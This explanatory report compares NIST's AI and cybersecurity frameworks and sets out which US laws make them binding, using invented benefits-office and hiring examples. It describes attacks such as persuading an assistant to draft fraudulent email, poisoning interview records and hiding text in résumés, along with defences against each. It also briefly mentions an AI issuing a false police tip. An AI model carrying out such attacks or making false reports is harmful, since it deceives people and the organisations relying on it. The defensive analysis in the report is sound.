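Some of the original action is also lost. Suppose a claimant persuades the assistant to write a convincing fraudulent email to someone else. Nobody has broken into the office's systems, so the office might still pass an ordinary penetration test. MS-2.7-007 explicitly covers this case because it includes abuse of a model to attack other systems. NIST also labels the action with the risks of harmful bias and dangerous content, so a red team working from the Generative AI Profile might also look for insulting replies to claimants, which a team working only from CA-08 would have little reason to do.

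Inventories are simpler to match across the documents. Under GV-1.6-001, an organisation adds its generative AI systems to its AI inventory. This corresponds to ID.AM-02, which covers inventories of software, services and systems, and to two controls, PM-05 (a list of systems) and CM-08 (the components of each system). The office could keep a single inventory with fields from both sources. The Generative AI Profile suggests recording the origin of the data, known problems, the people responsible for oversight and the underlying model. For defensive AI, Megas and colleagues add keys, connections to other systems, and permissions.

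The two profiles differ on AI embedded in other products. Under GV-1.6-002, an organisation defines any inventory exemptions for generative AI embedded in application software. Megas and colleagues warn that embedded AI is hard to identify and makes inventories hard to keep current. An office that exempted the writing assistant in its word processor would save paperwork, but its security team might then not know that the assistant could read confidential letters. A safer exemption would excuse such tools from the longer AI inventory entry but keep them on the security inventory.

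### Four functions against six

The AI RMF and CSF 2.0 both divide their guidance into functions, but the functions do not correspond one to one. The table gives the closest matches, again judged by wording.

| AI RMF function | Closest matches in CSF 2.0 | Subjects with no real match in CSF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Govern, for legal duties, risk tolerance, roles and suppliers; Identify, for inventories | Feedback from outsiders on a system's effects on individuals and society (GOVERN 5.1) |
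| Map | Identify, for the likelihood and impact of threats | Whether the intended purpose justifies using AI at all |
| Measure | Identify, for tests and evaluations; Detect, for monitoring | Fairness (MEASURE 2.11), explanation (2.9) and environmental impact (2.12) |
| Manage | Identify, for choosing responses to risk; Respond and Recover, for incidents | Sustaining the value of a system in use (MANAGE 2.2) |

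The codes are also easy to confuse because both frameworks have a Govern function. GV-1.3-001 is an action in the Generative AI Profile under the AI RMF's Govern function, while GV.RM-02 is an outcome under the CSF's Govern function.

The matching entries GV.RM-02 and GV-1.3-001 both concern how much risk an organisation will accept, but they differ widely in scope. Under GV.RM-02, the benefits office adds AI to its statement of acceptable cybersecurity risk. Under GV-1.3-001, it weighs nine factors when it sorts generative AI systems into risk tiers. These include new security vulnerabilities, but also harm to fundamental rights, psychological effects on users, and different effects on different groups. The office could cover both entries in one policy, but a policy that satisfied GV.RM-02 might address only a few of the nine factors.

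The AI RMF also has gaps. It has no function like Protect in CSF 2.0, which covers subjects such as identities, backups and secure configuration. Its only subcategory devoted to security is MEASURE 2.7, one of 13 in the MEASURE 2 category. This is sensible if the reader follows NIST's reference to the CSF. A reader who uses only the AI RMF will know that the office should evaluate its assistant's security, but not how to give the assistant an identity or limit what it can open.

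The AI RMF also gives more weight to the decision whether to use a system. NIST expects the Map function to produce enough information for an initial decision on whether to proceed, and the Generative AI Profile suggests minimum performance thresholds for approving deployment and a plan for halting a system whose risks are unacceptable. CSF 2.0 has no equivalent step, and the closest one in the security documents is the authorize step in the older RMF. A federal office could make both the security decision and the AI RMF decision at that step if it reviewed the fairness results as well as the security assessment.

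### Secure development and misuse

SP 800-218A and the draft AI 800-1, which NIST plans to use in the overlays, share a history with the Generative AI Profile. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a companion to the AI RMF, and in April 2024 NIST released two drafts on managing generative AI risks, one as a companion to the AI RMF and the other to the SSDF. On July 26, 2024, it published three final guidance documents, including the Generative AI Profile and SP 800-218A, along with the first draft of AI 800-1 and a free tool for testing AI against attacks, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the documents remained available.

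SP 800-218A is another kind of profile. It adds practices for AI models to the SSDF, a set of practices for software developers that includes protecting source code and responding to reports of flaws. One of the added practices is to analyse data before training for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering. Although SP 800-218A is a security document, it lists bias, a fairness problem, alongside attacks because a developer who is already examining the training data can look for both at once. This is a good example for the overlays to follow, since NIST so far deals with bias in them mainly in passing.

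AI 800-1 covers how people might misuse a powerful model, for instance to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This can happen when the model is working as designed and nobody has broken into anything, so a developer could meet every confidentiality requirement and still have a serious misuse problem. Misuse and security overlap in model theft, and managing that risk was one of the objectives in the 2024 draft. The controls on model weights in the previous section therefore also protect people outside the company.

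The current text of AI 800-1 is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft from the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. A "dual-use" model has both useful and dangerous applications. The guidelines are voluntary, and comments closed on March 15, 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST still called AI 800-1 a draft on the overlay project's page in October 2026, so the planned overlay for developers depends partly on a document whose status has not changed in nearly two years.

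AI 800-1 does not fill the gap on fairness either. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, noted in its comments on the second draft that the guidelines do not help developers prevent improper bias or unlawful discrimination. The group welcomed NIST's clearer statement of this limited scope, since one document could not cover every important risk. But a developer that used SP 800-218A, AI 800-1 and the overlays together would still need the AI RMF, or something like it, for most questions about fairness.

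### Revising the AI RMF

NIST has been revising the AI RMF since the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. According to NIST's AI resource site, the plan tasked it with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NIST does not list security among the subjects to remove.

The White House made the recommendation in a part of the plan about free speech. It argued that developers should build AI with freedom of expression in mind and that government policy should not interfere. On this view, even a voluntary federal framework could encourage companies to suppress lawful opinions if it treats misinformation as a risk. People also disagree about what counts as misinformation, which makes it an awkward subject for an agency that specializes in measurement. NIST acknowledged in the Generative AI Profile that there was no agreed method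 for estimating generative AI's environmental impact, which lends some support to a similar argument about the environment.

However, the fact that a risk is hard to measure is a weak reason to leave it out. NIST also described the science of measuring AI and its safety as generally immature, so the same reasoning would count against much of the framework. The AI RMF already has a subcategory, MEASURE 3.2, for tracking risks that current techniques cannot assess well.

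Security is also an argument against deleting these subjects. The Generative AI Profile includes fake images and impersonation in its information integrity risk, and NIST's example is a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. The Cyber AI Profile covers much the same technology under Thwart. If NIST removed false content from the AI RMF altogether, security teams would still have to deal with it, but the general AI risk framework would no longer mention it.

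The same is true of diversity. The AI RMF's GOVERN 3 category refers to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. One of its subcategories calls for a team diverse in demographics, professional disciplines and experience to inform decisions about AI risk. Megas and colleagues similarly recommend that legal, technical, purchasing and governance staff work together on AI security. NIST could drop the DEI wording and keep the advice about mixing disciplines.

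How much the AI RMF changes will depend on whether NIST removes only the three terms or also the subjects they refer to. The executive summary uses none of the terms, but it mentions inequitable outcomes, the environment and the planet. A narrow edit could rename GOVERN 3 and leave the fairness material, including MEASURE 2.11, untouched, while a broad one could remove environmental impact and much of the framework's material on unequal treatment. Because the instruction is about "references", the narrow edit could be enough. The instruction names only the AI RMF, so it is unclear whether NIST must also revise the Generative AI Profile, which uses the word "misinformation".

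NIST does not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan. In June, the project's main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried only the notice that version 1.0 "is being revised" and still offered the 2023 document for download. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on September 30, 2026, still lists the AI RMF under its old name.

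The delay affects the Cyber AI Profile directly. NIST has a fair reason not to cite subcategories it might renumber or delete, but security teams mostly need links to parts of the AI RMF that the instruction does not mention. NIST could refer to MEASURE 2.7 and GOVERN 1.6 in the next draft, mark the references as provisional, and correct the numbers later. It already publishes crosswalks, tables that match the AI RMF to other documents, so the format would be familiar.

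### A new profile and two shared subjects

NIST has continued to build on the AI RMF during the revision. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will suggest risk management practices to operators that use AI, such as the water company from the previous sections. The company's pump model could miss a worn bearing because someone altered the sensor readings, or because the company had installed a new type of pump missing from the training data. The company could use the security documents for the first problem. It could use the new profile for the second, depending on what NIST puts in it, but the profile is still only a concept.

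Elsewhere NIST has begun to treat attacks and other failures together. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. That would include a case like Claude's false police tip, which involved no attacker. NIST lists an update of SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, among the areas for future work. If the update covers the same range of incidents, an organisation could use one procedure to report harm caused by its AI system, even before anyone knew whether an attacker was responsible.

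NIST is also revising SP 800-221, a guide for senior managers on technology risk. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes how the October 2026 draft groups AI with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains so that executives can compare the risks and divide money among them. Managers express each risk in terms of money, reputation or the organisation's mission. Paying older people late is a failure of the benefits office's mission, so the claim sorter's bias would belong on its list of risks. A private company whose AI harmed outsiders might record only the expected fines and bad publicity, which could be much smaller than the harm.

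## What does each approach cover when a company screens job applicants with AI?

NIST's draft overlay would help a company stop people from tampering with its screening model or using it to uncover information about applicants. It would do little about a model that learned from unaltered records to reject one group too often. The company would need to test for that problem separately, and NIST covers such tests in its AI Risk Management Framework.

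Recruitment is the second of the two uses of predictive AI in the January 2026 outline. NIST describes a model that scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening. The company updates the model after successful or unsuccessful interviews and hires. Unlike the water company's sensor readings, the résumés come from the public, so anyone can send the model a file.

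In this invented example, a delivery company uses an AI model to screen applicants for depot supervisor jobs. Each year 2,000 people apply, 1,200 men and 800 women. The model, which runs on a cloud provider's servers, selects 600 of them for interview, and the company hires 100. The company retrains the model every three months on the latest results.

### Poisoned interview records

The model learns from interview results, so a person who can change the results can influence which applicants it selects. Suppose an attacker steals a recruiter's password, looks up the 40 people interviewed last year who had trained at one college, and changes 25 of their results from "successful" to "unsuccessful". After the next update, the model gives graduates of that college lower scores.

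Those 25 records are only about 4% of the year's interviews, so the model's overall accuracy may barely change. Developers who monitor accuracy can usually detect poisoning that ruins a whole model, but they may miss this kind. Vassilev and colleagues describe this attack, subpopulation poisoning, in NIST's attack taxonomy. The attacker needs to know very little about the model, and the number of false records required depends on the size of the targeted group.

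Several controls would help the company:

- **AC-06, Least Privilege.** Recruiters can add results for their own interviews but cannot edit old ones. The software that retrains the model has its own account, which can open only the data it needs.
- **SI-10, Information Input Validation.** The system accepts a result only if it matches an interview in the calendar and comes from the person who conducted it.
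- **SI-04(02), Automated Real-Time Analysis.** The security team gets an alert when one account changes many records, or when results for one group suddenly fall.
- **CM-04, Impact Analyses.** Before an update goes live, the company runs the old and new versions on the same résumés and compares their selections.

The last check could reveal the most. If the old version selected 32 of 100 test résumés from the college's graduates and the new one selects 13, the company should hold back the update and examine the records. But it will see the drop only if it compares applicants by college, which is one of countless ways to group them. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a mathematical result on the limits of defences against this attack, so the company should not expect any filter to catch every case.

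A dishonest interviewer is harder to stop than someone using a stolen password, because the interviewer has permission to enter marks. If they hold a real interview and then enter a false low mark, the record passes every check on the list. A prejudiced interviewer who sincerely believed the marks would leave the same 25 records and affect the model the same way.

### Résumés written to mislead the model

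An applicant could attempt an evasion attack by copying the whole job advertisement into a résumé in tiny white letters. A recruiter would see a normal page, but the screening software would read every word and might give the applicant a higher score.

SI-10 is the natural control, but NIST has so far only listed it for the full overlay and has not explained how to apply it to AI. The company could convert each file to an image and extract the text from the image, so that the model receives only what a person would see. The company should ignore any hidden text and still consider the applicant, because some harmless files contain invisible text, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

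The company can also test the model before using it. Under SA-15(01), it could take 100 résumés that the model rejected, add phrases from the job advertisement and see how many pass. If the company has set a limit of five and 18 pass, it should not deploy the model. Once a model is in use, SI-04(02) could help the company spot someone who sends in dozens of slightly different résumés to find out what works.

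These measures deal with tricks in the file better than with tricks in the writing. Describing real experience in the exact words of the advertisement isn't an attack, and careers advisers have long recommended it. An applicant may also invent a plausible job, which no format check will detect, so the company still needs to check references before it hires anyone.

### Learning who has applied

People often apply for jobs without telling their current employer. Suppose a manager at a rival firm wants to know whether an employee has applied to the delivery company. The manager gets a login to the screening service, submits the employee's résumé and looks at the score. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so an unusually confident score may mean the résumé was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference.

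NIST suggests basing the frequency of the leak tests under SC-07(10) on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. It also quotes the taxonomy's warning that extraction works better for attackers who already know more. The warning comes from the taxonomy's chapter on generative AI, but it fits this case well because an employer already knows most of what is in its employee's résumé.

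The company could give a tester 100 résumés, half of them from the training data, and ask which ones the model was trained on. Guessing would get about 50 right. If the tester gets 64 right, the model is probably revealing which résumés it was trained on. The company could then have the service return only "interview" or "reject" instead of a precise score, which fits SI-15 (Information Output Filtering), and repeat the test. A result of 53 would be within the range of chance, though a more skilful attacker might still do better.

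SI-04(02) adds an alert for unusual queries, such as a login that submits the same résumé many times, if the cloud provider shares its activity records. An attacker who wants many applicants' details would probably target the stored résumés anyway, and the company relies on its ordinary controls to protect those.

### The same model with no attacker

Now suppose that none of this has happened. The training records are genuine, the résumés are honest, no data has leaked and the company has passed its security assessment. These are the model's selections for the year:

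| Applicants | Applied | Selected for interview | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,200 | 420 | 35% |
| Women | 800 | 180 | 22.5% |

US enforcement agencies have long used a rule of thumb for such gaps, the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result for any race, sex or ethnic group is below 0.8, the agencies will generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, which means that the procedure disadvantages that group. For the delivery company:

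22.5% ÷ 35% = 0.64

The model fails because its ratio of women's to men's selection rates is below 0.8. To reach 0.8 with the men's rate unchanged, it would have to select 224 women (28%) instead of 180.

The ratio alone doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. Among 2,000 applicants, a difference of 12.5 percentage points is about six times the standard error, a measure of how much such differences vary by luck, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. At a single depot with 60 male and 40 female applicants, selecting 21 men and nine women would also give a ratio of 0.64, but the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors, and the company should collect more data before drawing a conclusion.

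A low ratio also doesn't prove that a screening method is unfair, since the method may measure something the job really requires. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), treats whether it does as the central question for any screening device. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that AI tools can shut out qualified workers because the data behind them does not sufficiently reflect everyone. Sometimes nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain the rejection.

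At the delivery company, the cause is career breaks. Past managers preferred people who had worked full time without interruption, and the model learned this preference from their decisions. More of the women than the men had taken several years off to look after children. The model isn't given an applicant's sex, but it lowers the scores of people with long breaks, which has much the same effect as lowering women's scores directly.

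The EEOC may soon withdraw the federal guidelines that contain the rule. It put a plan to rescind them on its regulatory agenda in the summer (Seyfarth, *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements*, 2026) and has sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The company could still use the calculation as an internal check.

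### What the company would do under the AI RMF

The AI RMF sets no pass mark for fairness, such as the four-fifths rule, so the company would have to choose its own measures and limits. It could also use the overlay for security, since NIST invites organisations to draw on both the overlays and the AI RMF Playbook, a companion guide with suggested actions.

Under Map, the company would first work out what the model should predict. "Success" could mean doing well in an interview or doing well in the job. If the training data mostly records interviews, the model will learn what interviewers like, which may have little to do with running a depot. The company would also identify who could lose out, including people who never find out that software rejected them.

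The company would then ask whether it needs the model. Reading 2,000 résumés at five minutes each takes about 167 hours a year, or roughly a month of one recruiter's time. Saving that time is a fairly small benefit compared with the risk of turning away good supervisors. A company with 200,000 applicants might reasonably decide differently.

Under Measure, the company would calculate selection rates by group and test whether the model's predictions are valid. For the second task, recruiters could reread a random sample of 200 men's and 200 women's résumés without seeing the scores. Suppose they consider 80 people in each group qualified:

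| Qualified applicants in the sample | Model selected | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 men | 61 (76%) | 19 (24%) |
| 80 women | 40 (50%) | 40 (50%) |

The recruiters found equal numbers of qualified men and women, but the model rejected the women about twice as often. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the four-fifths ratio, because it compares people whom recruiters thought could do the job. But it depends on the recruiters' judgment, and they may share the old managers' preferences. The company could check that by comparing the later performance of supervisors who had career breaks with that of supervisors who didn't.

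The company also can't rely on retraining to correct the model. The company learns how people perform only if it interviews or hires them, so it never discovers what the 40 rejected women would have achieved. The next version of the model will train on a pool that the current version has already filtered. To get better evidence, the company could interview a small random sample of rejected applicants each quarter.

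Under Manage, the company would decide whether to fix the model, limit it or stop using it. Suppose it removes career breaks from the data and retrains the model. The model again selects 600 people, now 378 men (31.5%) and 222 women (27.75%), and the ratio rises to 0.88. On the recruiters' sample, it now selects 58 of the 80 qualified men and 52 of the 80 qualified women. The model passes the four-fifths test, but it is still somewhat less likely to select qualified women in the sample than qualified men.

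The company might accept that gap for now, or have a recruiter read every résumé just below the cut-off. Either way, it would record the decision, let rejected applicants ask for a human review, and repeat the measurements after each update. It would also need other tests for age and disability, which the four-fifths rule doesn't cover.

### Could the overlay catch the unfair model?

The overlay touches on these problems under CM-04, where NIST mentions bias and drift (a gradual change in how a model behaves) after configuration changes. NIST also proposes adding several privacy controls to the full overlay, including controls on consent and the quality of personal data. The table shows how the original, unfair model would fare under the most relevant controls.

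| Control | What it covers | Effect on the unfair model |
|---|---|---|
| CM-04, Impact Analyses | The effects of a change before the organisation makes it | May miss the bias if each version is as unfair as the last |
| SI-18, Personally Identifiable Information Quality Operations | Whether personal data is accurate, relevant, up to date and complete | Finds no error, because the résumés record the career breaks correctly |
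| PT-04, Consent | Whether people can agree to the use of their data before anyone collects it | None, because an applicant can agree to the screening and still face an unfair model |
| PT-07, Specific Categories of Personally Identifiable Information | Special conditions for sensitive data | Little, because the model never sees the applicant's sex |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | Standards that developers set and test against | Blocks the model only if the company includes fairness in its standards |

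CM-04 is the closest NIST's draft text comes to addressing fairness, but its warning about bias concerns changes, and the delivery company's model was unfair from its first day. If one version selects women at 22.5% and the next at 22%, comparing the two will show almost no change, so the company would also need to compare men and women within each version. The warning also appears only in the control's discussion, while the formal requirement is limited to security and privacy effects.

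SI-18 could cover more if read generously, because it requires the company to check whether personal data is relevant. The company might conclude that a ten-year-old career break is irrelevant to running a depot. However, a privacy officer would more likely ask whether the company needs to hold the information at all. The control would not prompt that officer to calculate selection rates, and NIST has not yet written advice on applying it to AI.

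Consent offers applicants even less protection. Someone who needs a job may feel unable to refuse AI screening, and someone who agrees cannot know how the model treats other applicants. The gap between 35% and 22.5% is visible only in the results for the whole group.

SA-15(01) is the most promising place for the company to add a fairness check. NIST presents quality metrics mainly as a way to measure resistance to attacks, but leaves organisations to define them. The delivery company could add a minimum selection ratio of 0.8 and a maximum gap in rejections of qualified applicants, then use the same checkpoint to block both vulnerable and unfair models. The draft overlay does not require these fairness metrics, so another company could follow it faithfully without them.

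### When security or privacy works against fairness

The company cannot apply every safeguard at full strength. In slides on the attack taxonomy, Vassilev states that no AI system can maximise all the qualities of trustworthy AI at once, so organisations have to set priorities. For example, explainability can conflict with resistance to attacks. If the company tells applicants exactly what lowered their scores, a woman with a career break can challenge the decision, but other applicants can use the same information to write misleading résumés.

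Differential privacy (SI-19(06)) adds noise to protect individual records, which creates a conflict that the company can calculate. Under the formal definition, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The company chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy but requires more noise.

Suppose the company wants to know how many past supervisors did well, and sets ε at 0.1. A standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, in this case 10 people, to each count:

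| Past supervisors | Number | Did well | True success rate | Typical error from the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 960 | 720 | 75% | About 1 percentage point |
| Career break | 40 | 30 | 75% | 25 percentage points |

The two groups performed equally well, and the noise is the same size for both. It barely changes the large group's measured success rate, but it could make the small group's 75% rate look like 50%. The company would then have false evidence that people with career breaks make worse supervisors.

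Training a complete model with differential privacy is more complicated, but researchers have measured a similar effect. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) compared neural networks trained with and without it. Differential privacy reduced accuracy much more for groups with few examples in the training data. In a model that classified people's gender from photographs, the private version was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in the ordinary version. The paper also reports the effect in a model that judged the sentiment of text.

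The experiments didn't include hiring models, so the size of the loss for résumés is uncertain. The delivery company could train both versions and compare how often each rejects qualified men and women. If the private version is much worse for women, the company might choose a larger ε or rely instead on restricting who can query the model.

Defences against poisoning can harm small groups too. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that remove suspicious records before training, on the basis that poisoned records typically look different from genuine ones. Records of successful supervisors with long career breaks may also look different because there are few of them, so a filter could delete the records the model needs to learn to stop penalising such breaks. The company should check which groups its filter removes most often before it accepts the results.

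The company faces a similar choice about which records to keep. It needs logs of who changed which interview result to investigate a poisoning attack, and applicants' sex and ethnicity to calculate selection rates. But keeping all this for years gives a thief more to steal. NIST's proposed list includes both AU-02, on logging events, and SI-12(02), on minimising personal information in testing and training. In July 2026, Seyfarth reported that employers still had to keep enough records to assess the impact of their selection procedures, although the EEOC planned to end that requirement too.

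Deleting the demographic data would improve privacy, but the company could then no longer tell whether its model was treating women unfairly. It could instead keep that data in a separate database, linked to applications only by a random code, and let one analyst produce totals for each group. Neither the recruiters nor the model would have access to the data. For very small groups, the analyst should combine several quarters before sharing a total, because a figure for one or two people could reveal who they are.

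## Who has to follow these documents?

Federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53 to most of their information systems and use the CSF to manage cybersecurity risk. They also have to take precautions similar to those in the AI RMF for their most consequential AI systems, but they don't have to follow the AI RMF. Private organisations can usually ignore all three unless a contract requires one, though some state laws reward companies that follow them. The Cyber AI Profile and COSAiS drafts are optional for everyone.

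### How SP 800-53 becomes compulsory

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information, including information on systems that contractors run for it. Agencies must also comply with the security standards the Commerce Department issues. One of these is FIPS 200, under which agencies must meet minimum requirements by using controls from SP 800-53.

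The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees federal agencies for the White House. The 2016 version of its Circular A-130 requires agencies to apply NIST's 800-series guidelines unless OMB says otherwise. Agencies normally have a year to apply a new or revised guideline to an existing system, but a new system must comply as soon as it goes into use.

If the benefits office is part of a federal agency, it must apply SP 800-53 to its claim sorter, though it can tailor the controls. FISMA sets no fine for an agency that falls short, but the agency's inspector general reviews its security every year, and a senior official can refuse to authorise the system. National security systems follow separate rules, which also draw on SP 800-53.

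SP 800-53 applies to cloud companies through FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing cloud services. If a federal agency rents a language model over the internet, the service will normally need a FedRAMP authorization. In the traditional process, an independent assessor tests the service against SP 800-53 baselines. FedRAMP has added controls to these baselines and set many of the organization-defined parameters. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment results. A model provider doesn't have to follow SP 800-53, but it would find it hard to sell to the government if it didn't.

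In 2025 FedRAMP began testing another process, called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence that a service meets broad security goals. NIST has written its overlays control by control, so they would fit the traditional process more easily. Under either process, the authorization covers only the provider's service, so the benefits office still has to decide which claims its assistant can open and whether the assistant can send email.

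### Does an overlay bind an agency?

An overlay does not bind an agency automatically. It becomes mandatory for the benefits office if OMB or the office's parent agency requires it. The office can also commit itself by writing the overlay's controls into the claim sorter's security plan. Once the senior official approves that plan, an assessor will check those controls like any others.

Whether agencies must follow the overlays also depends on the series in which NIST publishes them. Under Circular A-130, agencies must apply NIST's Special Publications, but they must apply its Interagency or Internal Reports (IRs) only where appropriate and when OMB directs it. The overlays and the Cyber AI Profile both carry IR numbers, so agencies would not have to follow even the final versions without a further decision. NIST could avoid this step for a few essential controls by adding them to the baselines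 in SP 800-53B, which agencies already have to use. But those controls would then also apply to systems without AI, unless each agency removed them.

An agency cannot put off meeting existing requirements because NIST's drafts are unfinished. The draft Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) states in its front matter that those requirements "remain operative" while NIST is still working on a publication. The claim sorter therefore needs its moderate baseline now, even if NIST never finishes the overlay for predictive AI.

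### The CSF outside and inside government

President Trump made the CSF compulsory for agencies in May 2017 through Executive Order 13800. Each agency head must use it, "or any successor document", to manage cybersecurity risk. That wording covers CSF 2.0, but not clearly every Community Profile that NIST builds on it. Inspectors general also organise their annual FISMA reviews around the CSF's Functions, so they would probably notice if an agency neglected one.

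For companies, the CSF usually matters after a privacy violation or data breach. Under a 2021 law, when federal health officials decide on penalties for a privacy violation, they must consider whether a hospital had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. The CSF can count as one of these practices. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to the CSF, SP 800-53 or another listed standard. Neither law requires anyone to use the CSF.

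Regulators can also encourage use of the CSF without requiring it. When US banking regulators retired their own cybersecurity assessment tool in August 2025, they suggested CSF 2.0 as one alternative. Cyber insurers tend to ask about particular safeguards, such as tested backups and a second step at login, so their questionnaires are often closer to a short list of controls than to the CSF.

A contract can make any of these documents binding, including a draft. In its contract with the supplier of its maintenance model, the water company should list the outcomes it cares about, such as recording where training data came from, and the evidence it expects for each. It would struggle to prove that the supplier had broken a vague promise to "align with the Cyber AI Profile". The contract should also name the December 2025 draft, since NIST may change the text.

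### OMB's rules for federal AI

OMB's main memorandum on federal AI, M-25-21, dates from April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to government services. The claim sorter would probably qualify, since it determines who gets paid first. The office would have to:

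- test the system before using it;
- assess its likely effects, have someone who did not work on it review that assessment, and have an official accept the remaining risk;
- monitor the system, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight;
- give people who are harmed a way to appeal.

OMB gave agencies a year to put these practices in place. After that, an agency had to stop using a high-impact system that did not comply, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

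Most of these steps have close equivalents in the AI RMF, and an office that had worked through Map, Measure and Manage would already have much of the evidence. But its legal duty is to follow the memorandum, which lists far fewer practices than the AI RMF. Even if NIST deleted a fairness subcategory, the office would still have to assess how the claim sorter affects the people who depend on it.

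Two other memoranda deal with buying AI. M-25-22, also from April 2025, covers AI contracts in general. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality for language models. Agencies have to pass some of the requirements in both memoranda on to private suppliers.

### State laws that reward the AI RMF

Colorado used to be the best-known example. Its 2024 AI act required companies that used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Companies could show this care with a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

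Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removes the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the required risk management programme. It also drops the affirmative defences and leaves discrimination to existing civil rights laws, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. Guides that still recommend adopting the AI RMF for protection under Colorado's AI law are therefore out of date.

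The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers employment, among other areas, so the delivery company would need to prepare if it screened applicants in Colorado. Its model rejects 1,400 people a year before a recruiter reads their résumés, which looks like material influence. The state's attorney general has until the day the law takes effect to issue rules on what the phrase means, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, so the company may have little time to adjust.

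Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, still offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk. The AI RMF should also count, which matters to the delivery company because its screening model is predictive and the Generative AI Profile fits it poorly.

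However, the delivery company might not need that defence. The Texas law prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in results is not enough to prove intent. The company did not intend its model to penalise women for career breaks, so the model might not violate this law, though other employment laws would still apply. The Texas law also refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, so if NIST removes subjects from that document, companies will need to do less to qualify for the defence, without any vote in Texas.

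Two other states, Montana and California, use different methods. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls, and whoever writes the policy must consider the AI RMF or a similar standard. The act would apply to the water company if it operated in Montana and let the model control its pumps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they take account of national standards and protect unreleased model weights. The developers decide which NIST documents to use, if any.

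### The defense acts for 2026 and 2027

Congress has gone further on AI security for the military. Its annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, contains two sections on protecting AI systems.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Department of Defense 180 days to adopt a policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, model extraction, tampering and supply chain attacks. It must also cover the use of "industry-recognized frameworks" and standards for testing and auditing. The department had to send Congress a report on its AI security, including any gaps, by August 31, 2026.

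Section 1513 is more important for companies. It requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then impose that framework on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host that AI. The framework covers model weights, training data and source code, and its strictest requirements are for the most capable systems. It must draw on existing documents, including NIST's 800 series, as far as feasible, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Congress set a deadline of June 16, 2026 for a progress update, but no deadline for the framework or the contract rule.

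The framework must also extend the department's existing security schemes, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The law firm Crowell & Moring titled its analysis *CMMC for AI*. Most contractors that handle such information must meet 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171, which is derived largely from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. If the company that supplies the water company's maintenance model also sold it to a naval base, the supplier would probably recognise many of the new requirements, because they would come from the same family of controls.

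CMMC will not be enough, because SP 800-171 is about confidentiality. A contractor could keep the naval base's sensor records secret and still train the model on false ones. Section 1513 specifically includes data poisoning and tampering, so the department will have to get integrity requirements elsewhere. NIST's overlay for predictive AI would be a natural source, if NIST finishes it in time. Neither section mentions COSAiS or the Cyber AI Profile, nor do the state laws.

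The Defense Department may not be in a hurry to add requirements. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast Section 1513 with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". The law requires the department to weigh better security against slower AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect that Congress will have to press for a serious analysis of that trade-off.

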